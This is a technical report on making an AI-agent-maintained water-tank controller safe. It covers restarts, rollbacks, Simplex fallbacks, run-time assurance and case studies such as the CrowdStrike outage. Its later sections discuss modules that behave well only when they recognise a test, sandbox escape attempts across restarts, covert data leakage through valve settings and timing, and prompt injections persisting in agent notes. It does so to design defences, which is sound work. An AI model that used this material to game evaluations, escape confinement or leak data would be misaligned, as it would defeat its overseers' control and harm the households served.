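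A restart may not repair state that the module damaged before it failed. In one Nooks experiment, 90% of file system restarts after a fault left files on the disk lost or damaged. Writing all pending changes to the disk before the restart reduced this to 10%. The tank module might crash halfway through writing calibration.csv, and every restarted copy would then load a broken table. The module can avoid this by writing a new file and switching to it only when the file is complete. The supervisor should also keep an older version, because a complete file can still contain wrong values.

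Shadow drivers reduce this danger by restoring a driver from what the shadow recorded, not from what the driver saved. They log only a small part of the traffic, so there are fewer places where damage could go unnoticed. They still depend on catching the failure early. In 3 of the 8 unsuccessful recoveries in the large experiment, the driver had already corrupted the application beyond repair.

A restart can't undo effects that have already left the system. Swift and colleagues give the example of a driver that prints a bad cheque. A restart also can't recover water that has overflowed from the tank or take back a leaked record of the households' water use. The supervisor should save the module's log and memory before a restart erases them.

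### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recurring fault of recent years came from CrowdStrike, an American security company whose Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Falcon included a Windows kernel driver that loaded early during startup so that malicious software couldn't run first. CrowdStrike updated the driver's code fairly slowly, but several times a day it sent out small data files that told the driver what to look for.

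On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a new version of one of these, Channel File 291. According to the company's analysis of August 2024, the file's format defined 21 input values, but the driver's code supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed the mismatch since the format came into use earlier that year, because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st position and the driver never read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the driver tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its array and crashed. The program that checked such files before release was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

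Windows stops the whole machine when a driver makes an invalid memory access in the kernel. When CrowdStrike's driver did this after reading a faulty file, the computer restarted, loaded the driver, read the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the affected machines couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

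The repair was simple. Someone had to start the machine in safe mode or in Windows' recovery environment, where the driver didn't load, then delete the file and restart normally. But this usually meant working on one machine at a time, often in person, and encrypted disks also required a recovery key. Microsoft released a tool that ran the repair from a USB stick. Some virtual machines recovered after as many as 15 restarts, presumably because the machine eventually stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the outage, that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

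Several measures in this report would have limited the damage. A bounds check would have turned the crash into an error message. A staged release, which sends an update to a few machines first, would have limited the crash to a small number of customers. CrowdStrike has since added both, and lets customers delay such updates. The driver could also have counted failed starts and returned to the previous file after the second failure. It would have had to save the count before reading the new file, because a crash erases everything in memory.

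Microsoft's quick machine recovery feature, which reached Windows 11 in 2025, lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start connect to the internet from the recovery environment and look for a fix. Microsoft also began requiring its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the results. In July 2025 it gave some of these partners a private preview of a platform for running security products outside the kernel, as ordinary processes.

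In November 2025, Microsoft said it would continue to support third-party kernel drivers while trying to reduce their number over several years. It had not yet announced a deadline for security products to leave the kernel. Security companies have a reason to be cautious about leaving, since a program outside the kernel may start later, monitor less of the system and be easier for an attacker to disable.

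If the product had run as an ordinary process, it would still have made the invalid read caused by Channel File 291 and crashed after every restart. But Windows would have kept running, so the machines could have downloaded the corrected file without anyone visiting them. For the same reason, the tank's supervisor should be able to replace the module's files without relying on the module.

### Restarting AI-generated modules

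If an AI agent revises the tank module every day, a new crash probably comes from the latest change, and the same version is likely to crash again after a restart. The supervisor should instead roll back to an earlier version. It needs a stored copy of that version with its fingerprint, and a rule for when to use it, such as three crashes in ten seconds. Storing one earlier version isn't enough if a fault takes days to appear. A slow memory leak that the agent introduced on Monday may not cause a crash until Thursday, and by then the previous three versions all have the leak.

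Asking the agent for a correction after each crash is riskier, because every restart then runs untested code and resets any failure count kept for a single version. The supervisor should count failures across versions and run the older version while the agent works on a correction.

After a rollback, the older version of a module may not be able to read data that the newer one wrote. Tanenbaum and colleagues describe the MINIX 3 team's plan for the opposite case, upgrading to a newer version. The old component finishes its current work and saves its state, and the new one converts that state to its own format before it takes over. This depends on the old component doing its part, which a supervisor can't count on if the module has crashed or is untrusted. It is safer for the supervisor to copy the module's data before each update and restore that copy along with the older version, although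 this loses any data the module has written since the copy was made.

The supervisor must also restore anything else that changed, such as a library that the new version replaced. It can't restore a remote tool that its owner has altered or a model that its provider has replaced, so an agent may behave differently after a rollback even though every local file is the same as before the update.

Disposable environments, like Claude.ai's containers, avoid much of this because a damaged file or a program left running doesn't carry over to the next session. The tank's supervisor could test each new version in an environment that it deletes afterwards. The live module needs some lasting data, such as its calibration, but the supervisor can store that outside the module's environment and mount it read-only.

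Agents are harder to reset because their memory is useful. An agent that maintains the module may keep notes about which changes worked. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection returns each time the agent starts if it gets into lasting state, which includes the agent's memory, instruction files, the user's folders and the working directories of scheduled agents. A restart then reloads the problem, as it did with Channel File 291, but without a crash to reveal it. For example, an agent might read a false instruction on a web page and write in its notes that the module no longer needs to limit the valve near the top of the tank. In a new session in a new container, the agent would read the note and might follow it.

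Anthropic expects that systems will increasingly need classifiers to check this material when a session starts. Such a check can miss things, such as a false note about valve limits that looks like any other engineering note. The supervisor can therefore also keep every version of the notes and record which session wrote each line and what that session had read. If an engineer later finds that a web page was malicious, the supervisor can remove everything the agent wrote after reading it. Without such a record, the safe choice is to restore the notes from before the agent first read the page, or to start with no notes.

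## Handing control to a simpler trusted component

Restarts and rollbacks don't help if every available version of the tank module opens the valve too far. A fallback controller then has to take control of the valve while there is still time to prevent an overflow. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s.

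Handing control to a simpler trusted component was originally a way to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement, partly because the last change to its control code had shut the plant down. Running three computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If the operator upgrades one computer, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If the operator upgrades two and the new version has a bug, they outvote the computer still running the old version.

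Simplex divides the work between three components instead:

- The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. For the tank, this is the module.
- The fallback controller does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The decision logic, which belongs to the supervisor's monitor, chooses in each period which controller sets the valve.

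The two controllers don't have to produce the same output, as long as the simpler one keeps the system safe. Sha and colleagues give the example of an oxygen mask, which is a poor replacement for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

In the developers' first demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked. In a second, with three computers, even someone with full administrative rights on one computer could not make the control worse. The developers ran both demonstrations themselves and did not report the number of attempts. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

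The Boeing 777 uses the same idea, according to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the range where the secondary one can still stabilise it.

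### The recoverable region

A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall one metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but its state isn't recoverable. The decision logic must switch to the fallback before the module drives the system into an unrecoverable state, because the fallback's guarantee doesn't hold there.

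The usual way to find such a region is with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its resting point and always falls while the fallback is in control. Write the state as a list of numbers x, such as a drone's height and speed. If the fallback makes the state change according to dx/dt = Ax, engineers look for a function of this form:

```
V(x) = xᵀPx
```

The function V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix, must be positive everywhere except at the resting point. AᵀP + PA must be negative definite, which makes V fall over time under the fallback. The recoverable region is the set of states for which V ≤ c. The fallback can't take the system out of this region, because V would have to rise. Engineers choose the largest c for which the whole region lies within the safety limits and the fallback never needs more force than the motors or valves can supply.

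Suppose a drone hovers one metre below a ceiling. Its height above the hover point is e metres, its upward speed is r metres per second, and the fallback applies an acceleration of −e − 2r. One suitable function is V = 3e² + 2er + r², which falls at a rate of 2e² + 2r². The largest c that keeps the region V ≤ c below the ceiling is 2.

| Height above hover point | Upward speed | V | Inside the region |
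|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | −1 m/s | 0.75 | yes |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | 2.75 | no |

The drone is at the same height in all three cases, but in the last it is rising too fast to pass the test. The test is cautious, since the fallback would stop this drone 0.77 metres above the hover point, well below the ceiling. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that an ellipsoid, the shape defined by xᵀPx ≤ c, takes little computation to check but remains conservative for nonlinear systems. The module therefore has to hand over control in some states where it could safely have kept it.

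### The threshold for the tank

One number, the water level, is enough to describe the tank's state. Suppose the tank is 10 metres deep and so narrow that the water can rise by 0.02 metres a second, twenty times the earlier rate. The monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback takes 5 seconds to close the valve. To be safe, assume full inflow until the valve has closed.

During those 5 seconds the water rises by up to 0.1 metres, so the recoverable region ends at 9.9 metres. The monitor has to act slightly earlier, because the module controls the valve for a whole period after each decision. A common technique, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes, is to shrink the region by the fastest rate of change times the length of a period, here 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 metres:

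```
threshold = 10 − 0.02 × (0.1 + 5) = 9.898 m
```

If the level is exactly 9.898 metres and the monitor accepts one more proposal, the water can reach 9.9 metres by the next decision. The fallback then starts to close the valve, and the water rises no higher than 10 metres. Above 9.898 metres, the fallback must already be in control.

| Conditions | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 − 0.02 × 5.1 | 9.898 m |
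| Valve takes 10 s to close | 10 − 0.02 × 10.1 | 9.798 m |
| Sensor may read 0.05 m too low | 9.898 − 0.05 | 9.848 m |
| Both | 9.798 − 0.05 | 9.748 m |

The assumption of full inflow is pessimistic. If the valve closes evenly and the inflow falls with it, the water rises only half as far, and the threshold could be 9.948 metres. But the monitor would then rely on the valve closing evenly every time, just to gain 5 centimetres of water.

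### Why the module's intentions don't matter

The threshold depends on the tank, the valve and the sensor, but not on the module. At or below 9.898 metres, the fallback can still prevent an overflow one period later, whatever setting the module proposes. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the module is buggy, has been taken over by an attacker, or deliberately behaves well only during tests. A classifier that catches 83% of harmful actions can't offer this guarantee, because its catch rate may change when the module changes.

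This holds only for overflow, the hazard in the model. The module could still leave the tank nearly empty before the morning peak, or leak information about the households through its choice of settings, without the water reaching the threshold. Preventing an empty tank requires a second threshold near the bottom and a fallback that opens the valve when the water drops to that level. This works only if the open valve lets in water at least as fast as the households draw it.

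The guarantee also depends on accurate sensor data. If the sensor reading sticks at 9 metres, the monitor will never hand over control. The supervisor can compare two independent sensors and close the valve when they disagree, but this fails if the module can change the readings of both.

The trusted unit must be the only component that can move the valve. Sha and colleagues require all communication between the untrusted software and the rest of the system, possibly including device input and output, to go through the trusted unit. If the module could reopen the valve through a forgotten maintenance connection, it could bypass the threshold. The isolation described in earlier sections is also needed to stop the module from overwriting the monitor or the fallback. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), for example, combines Simplex with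 a container around a drone's untrusted controller.

The model of the tank must also stay correct. If the valve wears out and takes 12 seconds to close, a handover at 9.9 metres would let the water rise to 10.14 metres and overflow. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. An operator should therefore time the valve regularly and adjust the threshold.

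Finally, the system needs a working fallback that runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that safety depends on the fallback and the decision logic running in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one can break the guarantee. For the tank, a spring that closes the valve when the power fails would cover many such faults, but it would not help if a stone jammed the valve open.

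### Returning control to the module

With a single threshold, control might switch back and forth many times a second. The fallback starts to close the valve at 9.898 metres, the households draw a little water, and the module gets control at 9.897 metres and opens the valve again. The tank wouldn't overflow, but the valve would wear out quickly. Engineers call this chattering, and the usual remedy is a second, lower threshold for returning control. If the module regains control only below 9.5 metres, the water takes at least 19.9 seconds to rise back to the first threshold.

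The water level doesn't show whether the module is working again. Sha and colleagues describe an upgrade procedure that also suits a restarted module. The new component calculates outputs from live data, but the system only monitors them until they settle, then switches over. The tank's supervisor might require a minute of reasonable proposals before returning control to the module, and stop returning it after three handovers in an hour. A module can still make reasonable proposals until it regains control and then misbehave. The first threshold would still prevent an overflow, so returning control by mistake harms the service without making the tank unsafe.

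*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead takes a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs to avoid sudden transitions. The average of a safe command and an unsafe one may be unsafe. If the module outputs 100 and the fallback outputs 0, equal weights give 50, and the tank keeps filling. A blended controller therefore needs its own safety proof, which is hard to produce.

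### Correcting outputs and checking plans

A full handover is a drastic response to a module that proposes 60 when 50 would be safe. A safety filter changes the 60 to 50 and leaves the module in control. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition, and picks the one closest to the module's proposal:

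```
dh/dt ≥ −α × h
```

The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. For the tank, let h be 9.9 minus the level and α be 0.1 per second. If the inflow is proportional to the setting u and nobody is drawing water, the condition becomes:

```
0.02 × u / 100 ≤ 0.1 × (9.9 − level)
u ≤ 500 × (9.9 − level)
```

| Water level | Highest setting allowed |
|---|---|
| 9.70 m | 100 |
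| 9.80 m | 50 |
| 9.85 m | 25 |
| 9.90 m | 0 |

This limit falls by at most 10 points a second. A valve that closes evenly in 5 seconds moves by 20 points a second, so it can keep up. The filter starts to restrict the module at 9.7 metres, earlier than Simplex but more gently. But it needs a more detailed model because it must predict the effect of every setting, whereas the Simplex threshold depends only on the worst case. Filters can also cause chattering of their own.

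Black-box Simplex, from *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), removes the requirement that engineers verify the fallback in advance. It checks a complete plan in each period:

1. The module proposes its next setting, and the fallback proposes a series of settings to follow it.
2. A trusted checker simulates the module's setting followed by the fallback's plan.
3. If the tank stays safe throughout, the supervisor applies the module's setting and stores the plan.
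4. Otherwise, or if the check takes too long, the supervisor follows the plan it stored earlier.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one in reserve. Each plan must end in a state that stays safe without further action, such as a closed valve. The fallback can then be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes, because the checker rejects bad plans. This approach requires a simulation in every period, and the guarantee now depends on the checker and its model.

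### Collision avoidance in fighter jets

The best evidence that such a handover works outside the laboratory comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in American fighter jets. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be unconscious or disoriented. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. At the last moment before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground.

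The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The laboratory helped develop the system, so the 98% estimate deserves some caution, but the rescues happened in service, not in simulations.

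The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's F-16s are also due to get it, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December.

Auto GCAS can be difficult to add to older aircraft. Taiwan asked for the system after a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers first had to develop a partly digital replacement. After another F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, the defence minister said that installation should finish by the end of 2027. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming that crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS can't act if the mission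 computer that supplies its data has failed. The tank's monitor likewise depends on its level sensor.

### The ASTM standard

ASTM, a standards organisation, turns this approach into requirements for unmanned aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which its catalogue lists as active. The approach is generally called run-time assurance because the evidence of safety comes partly from checks during operation, not only from checks of the design.

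The standard distinguishes the bound that the system must never cross, 10 metres for the tank, from the threshold that triggers the handover, 9.898 metres. It requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Exactly one component may control the output at any moment, and the fallback may use only data that a trusted component has checked. Designers must also work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can correct it. If ice could jam the tank's valve on very cold days, the coverage would exclude those days, and the operator couldn't rely on the arrangement then.

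Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted components must meet the level of assurance that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. This still reduces the work of verification, because there is much less code to verify. ASTM also intends the arrangement to let manufacturers upgrade the untrusted function with few changes to the certification. This would suit an AI agent that rewrites the tank module every day, as long as its changes never affect the monitor, the fallback or the assumptions behind the threshold. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

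### Learned controllers and AI agents

Simplex suits a neural network that sets a valve, because the proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works. Recent research therefore concentrates on the trusted side. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), for instance, generates backup controllers for different sampling periods, so that a system short of computing time can choose between them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that a car can still reach its remaining checkpoints, because the usual checks can miss a command that causes no collision but makes the route impossible to complete.

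Agents based on language models are much harder to fit into this scheme. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls Simplex particularly relevant to them, but leaves open how to apply it. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses the same separation to test language models' advice in industry. The model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible, but the paper states that Simplex's formal guarantee doesn't carry over. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can be enough. An agent's action has to fit the user's intent and the rules, suit the actual state of the environment and be physically feasible, and a system can verify these three things only at different stages of execution. The paper also argues that testing alone can't establish that an agent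 is safe, because nobody can list all its possible failures in advance. The same is true of the tank module, but the threshold works without a list because the module can make the tank overflow only through one valve.

Most software tasks lack a simple safe action and a measurable distance from harm. Water rises toward the brim at a limited speed, and closing the valve stops it. A misaddressed email, by contrast, is harmless until it is sent, and then no command can undo it. Doing nothing may also be harmful, if an agent stops halfway through moving a customer database or leaves a known security hole open.

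Some software tasks have a good fallback. In Sha's example, a fast, unverified program sorts a list. Trusted code prevents the program from adding, removing or changing items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. This works because "sorted" has an exact definition that is easy to check. It would not work for writing replies to customers, because there is no exact definition of a good reply and no simple verified program can write one.

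Operators can sometimes add a safety margin where a system lacks one. For systems that move in separate steps, Sha and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by the number of hazardous steps left before harm occurs. Their example is the childproof cap on a medicine bottle, which has to be pushed down before it will open. Similarly, a file system can move deleted files to a folder and erase them after 30 days, and a mail server can hold each message for ten minutes. During that time, restoring the file or cancelling the message is a simple safe action.

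*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) builds this into ARGUS, a framework for agents that look for another way to finish a task after a tool fails. ARGUS requires an independent copy of a file before the agent changes it, whichever tool the agent uses. The requirement comes from the host's rules, so the agent can't drop it by changing its plan. An overwritten file is then recoverable in nearly the same sense as a tank at 9.8 metres.

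An operator can't tell from a copy whether the agent's change was a mistake. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which reviews changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, has the same limitation. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic. To get closer to the tank's guarantee, an operator has to find a way to delay or reverse each kind of action. For payments, publications and messages to strangers, it may not be possible to delay the action, or keep it reversible, long enough for somebody to notice the error.

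## What changes when the module acts strategically

Code can behave strategically without containing an AI model. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust fully only while a test was running. The cars passed, but the results didn't show how much they emitted on the road.

Reliability calculations usually treat failures as accidents that are as likely in real use as in a test, regardless of who is watching. Many of these calculations are no longer valid when the module's behaviour depends on what it infers about its situation.

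### Testing

Suppose the tank module has a bug that opens the valve too far in 1% of its runs. If engineers carry out 300 independent test runs, the chance that the bug never appears is:

```
0.99^300 ≈ 0.049
```

The bug therefore escapes about 5% of the time. So 300 clean tests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is three divided by the number of clean tests. To show that the module returns a harmful setting less than once in a billion proposals, engineers would need three billion clean proposals, which would take nine and a half years at ten a second. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, even for accidental faults.

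Now suppose the module misbehaves in 1% of its real runs but behaves well whenever it recognises a test:

| Share of tests the module recognises | Chance of passing 300 tests |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| half | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| all | 100% |

If the module recognises every test, 30,000 clean tests provide no more evidence than 300. The engineers also can't tell from the test results which row of the table applies to them.

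Current AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's other models.

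These models were answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks how often a model says it is being tested, but cautions that silence is no evidence that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

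A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Most models may well behave the same in tests and in real use, but an operator who wants a guarantee has to show this for the particular model, which ordinary tests can't do.

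Engineers can make tests harder to recognise. This is fairly easy for the tank module, which receives only a level reading. The supervisor can test it on the same kind of machine, through the same channel, with a simulated tank that responds to the valve as the real one does. This takes far more work for an AI agent, because the files, web pages and error messages it reads must all be realistic. Enforcing the same limits in real use as in the test is more dependable, because the module then gains nothing by recognising a test.

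### Voting between several versions

Operators can also run three versions of a module and use the answer that at least two of them give. If each version is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong much less often:

```
exactly two wrong    3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
all three wrong      0.01³            = 0.000001
total                                   0.000298, or about 0.03%
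```

Three copies of one module don't achieve this. Given the same reading, they make the same mistake, so the error rate stays at 1%. Copies protect against a broken computer but not against a fault in the program they share.

The usual remedy is to have a separate team write each version, which is called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

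Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and many arose because students misunderstood the same thing. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

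Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result came from a single application. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the same specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometric error, computing the circle through three points instead of the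 smallest circle that contains them. Switching to another programming language or another company's agent often didn't remove the error.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would allow, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three. An operator who wants several versions of the tank module should therefore get them from different models, and still expect a much smaller benefit than the 0.03% calculation implies.

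These shared failures were all accidental. Copies of a strategic module could fail together far more reliably without exchanging messages, because each copy would draw the same inference from the same input.

### Agreement among components that may lie

Voting is harder without a trusted component to count the votes. Suppose computers A, B and C have to agree on whether to close the valve, and C has a Byzantine fault. C sends "close" to A and "open" to B. When A and B exchange the messages they received, B reports to A that C sent "open". A can't determine whether C sent conflicting messages or B is misreporting what C sent.

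Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that exchanging more messages doesn't solve this. To tolerate f Byzantine computers, a group needs at least 3f + 1 computers in total, so it needs four to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. Unforgeable signatures relax the requirement if messages arrive within a known time, because B can then show A exactly what C sent.

The tank needs only three versions of the module, rather than four, to outvote one bad one, because its supervisor is trusted and receives every proposal directly. With or without a trusted supervisor, the bound counts every faulty computer, whatever caused the fault. If four computers run copies of one strategic module, all four may be faulty at once, but the guarantee covers only one faulty computer.

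### Restarts as repeated attempts

Restarting cures many accidental failures, but for a module that probes its sandbox, each restart is another attempt. If the module has a 0.1% chance of escaping in each run, independently of the other runs, its chance over 1,000 runs is:

```
1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.632
```

With a limit of ten restarts a day, the module would need 100 days to reach this 63%. The figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which could make it too high or too low. A fixed program that loses all its data at each restart may repeat an attempt that has already failed, while an AI agent that keeps notes can avoid its earlier failures, so its chance of success may rise with each run.

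The supervisor can greatly reduce the danger by treating an attempt to escape differently from a crash. Suppose every run contains one attempt, and the supervisor shuts the module down for good the first time it notices a failed one:

| Share of failed attempts the supervisor notices | Chance of escape over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| none | 63% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

A monitor that catches only one attempt in ten is thus still very useful, as long as the supervisor doesn't respond to a detection by restarting the module again. But a strategic module might make only attempts that the monitor is bad at noticing, so the operator can't use past experience to estimate what share the monitor will catch. A permanent shutdown is also a problem when the cause was an innocent mistake, such as a module trying to open a log file that the operator forgot to permit, because the fallback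 controller would then run the tank until an engineer had investigated.

A module can deliberately crash itself at any time, so a restart shouldn't give it anything it didn't have before. The new copy should start with the same permissions or fewer and keep the old failure count.

### Confinement

A module may also stay inside its sandbox and keep the tank at a sensible level while leaking data through its ordinary output. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program and wants to stop it from sending the customer's data to its owner. Lampson points out that a program doing its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

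Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds. He wrote about computers that many customers shared, but each kind has a counterpart in the tank:

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | a file that the owner can read later | the module's saved data |
| Legitimate | the bill, which the owner has to receive | the valve setting |
| Covert | the program's effect on the speed of the system | the time the module takes to answer |

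The supervisor can deal with storage by denying the module access to any file that outsiders can read. The valve setting is harder to deal with because the module's job is to produce it, and anyone who can measure the flow in the inlet pipe can estimate the setting.

The amount of information in a channel depends on how many different messages it can carry. A choice among 101 settings carries log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits, and the module makes ten choices a second. The upper limit is therefore about 66.6 bits per second. The supervisor can lower it by accepting fewer values or by accepting them less often:

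| Permitted settings | One setting every | Upper limit | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 s | 66.6 bits/s | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 0.1 s | 34.6 bits/s | 4 seconds |
| 101 | 10 s | 0.67 bits/s | 3 minutes |
| 11 | 10 s | 0.35 bits/s | 6 minutes |

Changing the setting 100 times less often cuts the limit by a factor of 100, while reducing the number of possible values from 101 to 11 only halves it. These limits assume that an observer reads every setting exactly and that the module chooses settings without regard to the water level in the tank. A module that also has to keep the water at a reasonable level has fewer settings to choose from.

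Even the lowest limit protects only large amounts of data, so a small secret is safe only if the module never receives it. At 0.35 bits per second, a module could leak about 3.7 kilobytes a day. A single setting can reveal whether the households are away, because that takes only one bit.

### What confinement costs

Coarser settings make the module control the water level less accurately. In the fast-filling tank, a fully open valve raises the water by 2 centimetres a second, so the level could change by 20 centimetres before the module could correct it. Rounding to the nearest ten can add another centimetre of error in that time. The supervisor can still switch the valve to the fallback controller at any moment, so the overflow protection remains, but the fallback controller will take over more often.

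A covert timing channel requires a different defence. If an observer could distinguish ten response times within each 100-millisecond period, the module could send up to 33 bits per second through timing alone. The supervisor can hold each answer until the end of the period and then move the valve on a fixed schedule. As long as the module meets its deadline, the observer learns nothing from the response time, but every answer takes as long as the slowest one. That delay hardly matters for a valve, but it would for a web service that normally answers in 5 milliseconds.

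The supervisor can also reduce the number of observers. A supplier that receives live data on the valve's position could read a message its module has encoded in the valve's movements, so the operator might send the supplier only daily averages. That would make it harder for the supplier to work out why the module performed badly on a particular day.

Lampson adds that a confined program must not keep information from one call to the next, since it could save data now and release it later. Under this rule, the tank module could not learn from yesterday's demand. The supervisor could store the demand history and pass it to the module with each reading, but the module would then have more data to leak.

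Lampson's most complete remedy is masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the tank, the supervisor would have to choose each setting itself, which would leave no reason to run the module. Lampson describes limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

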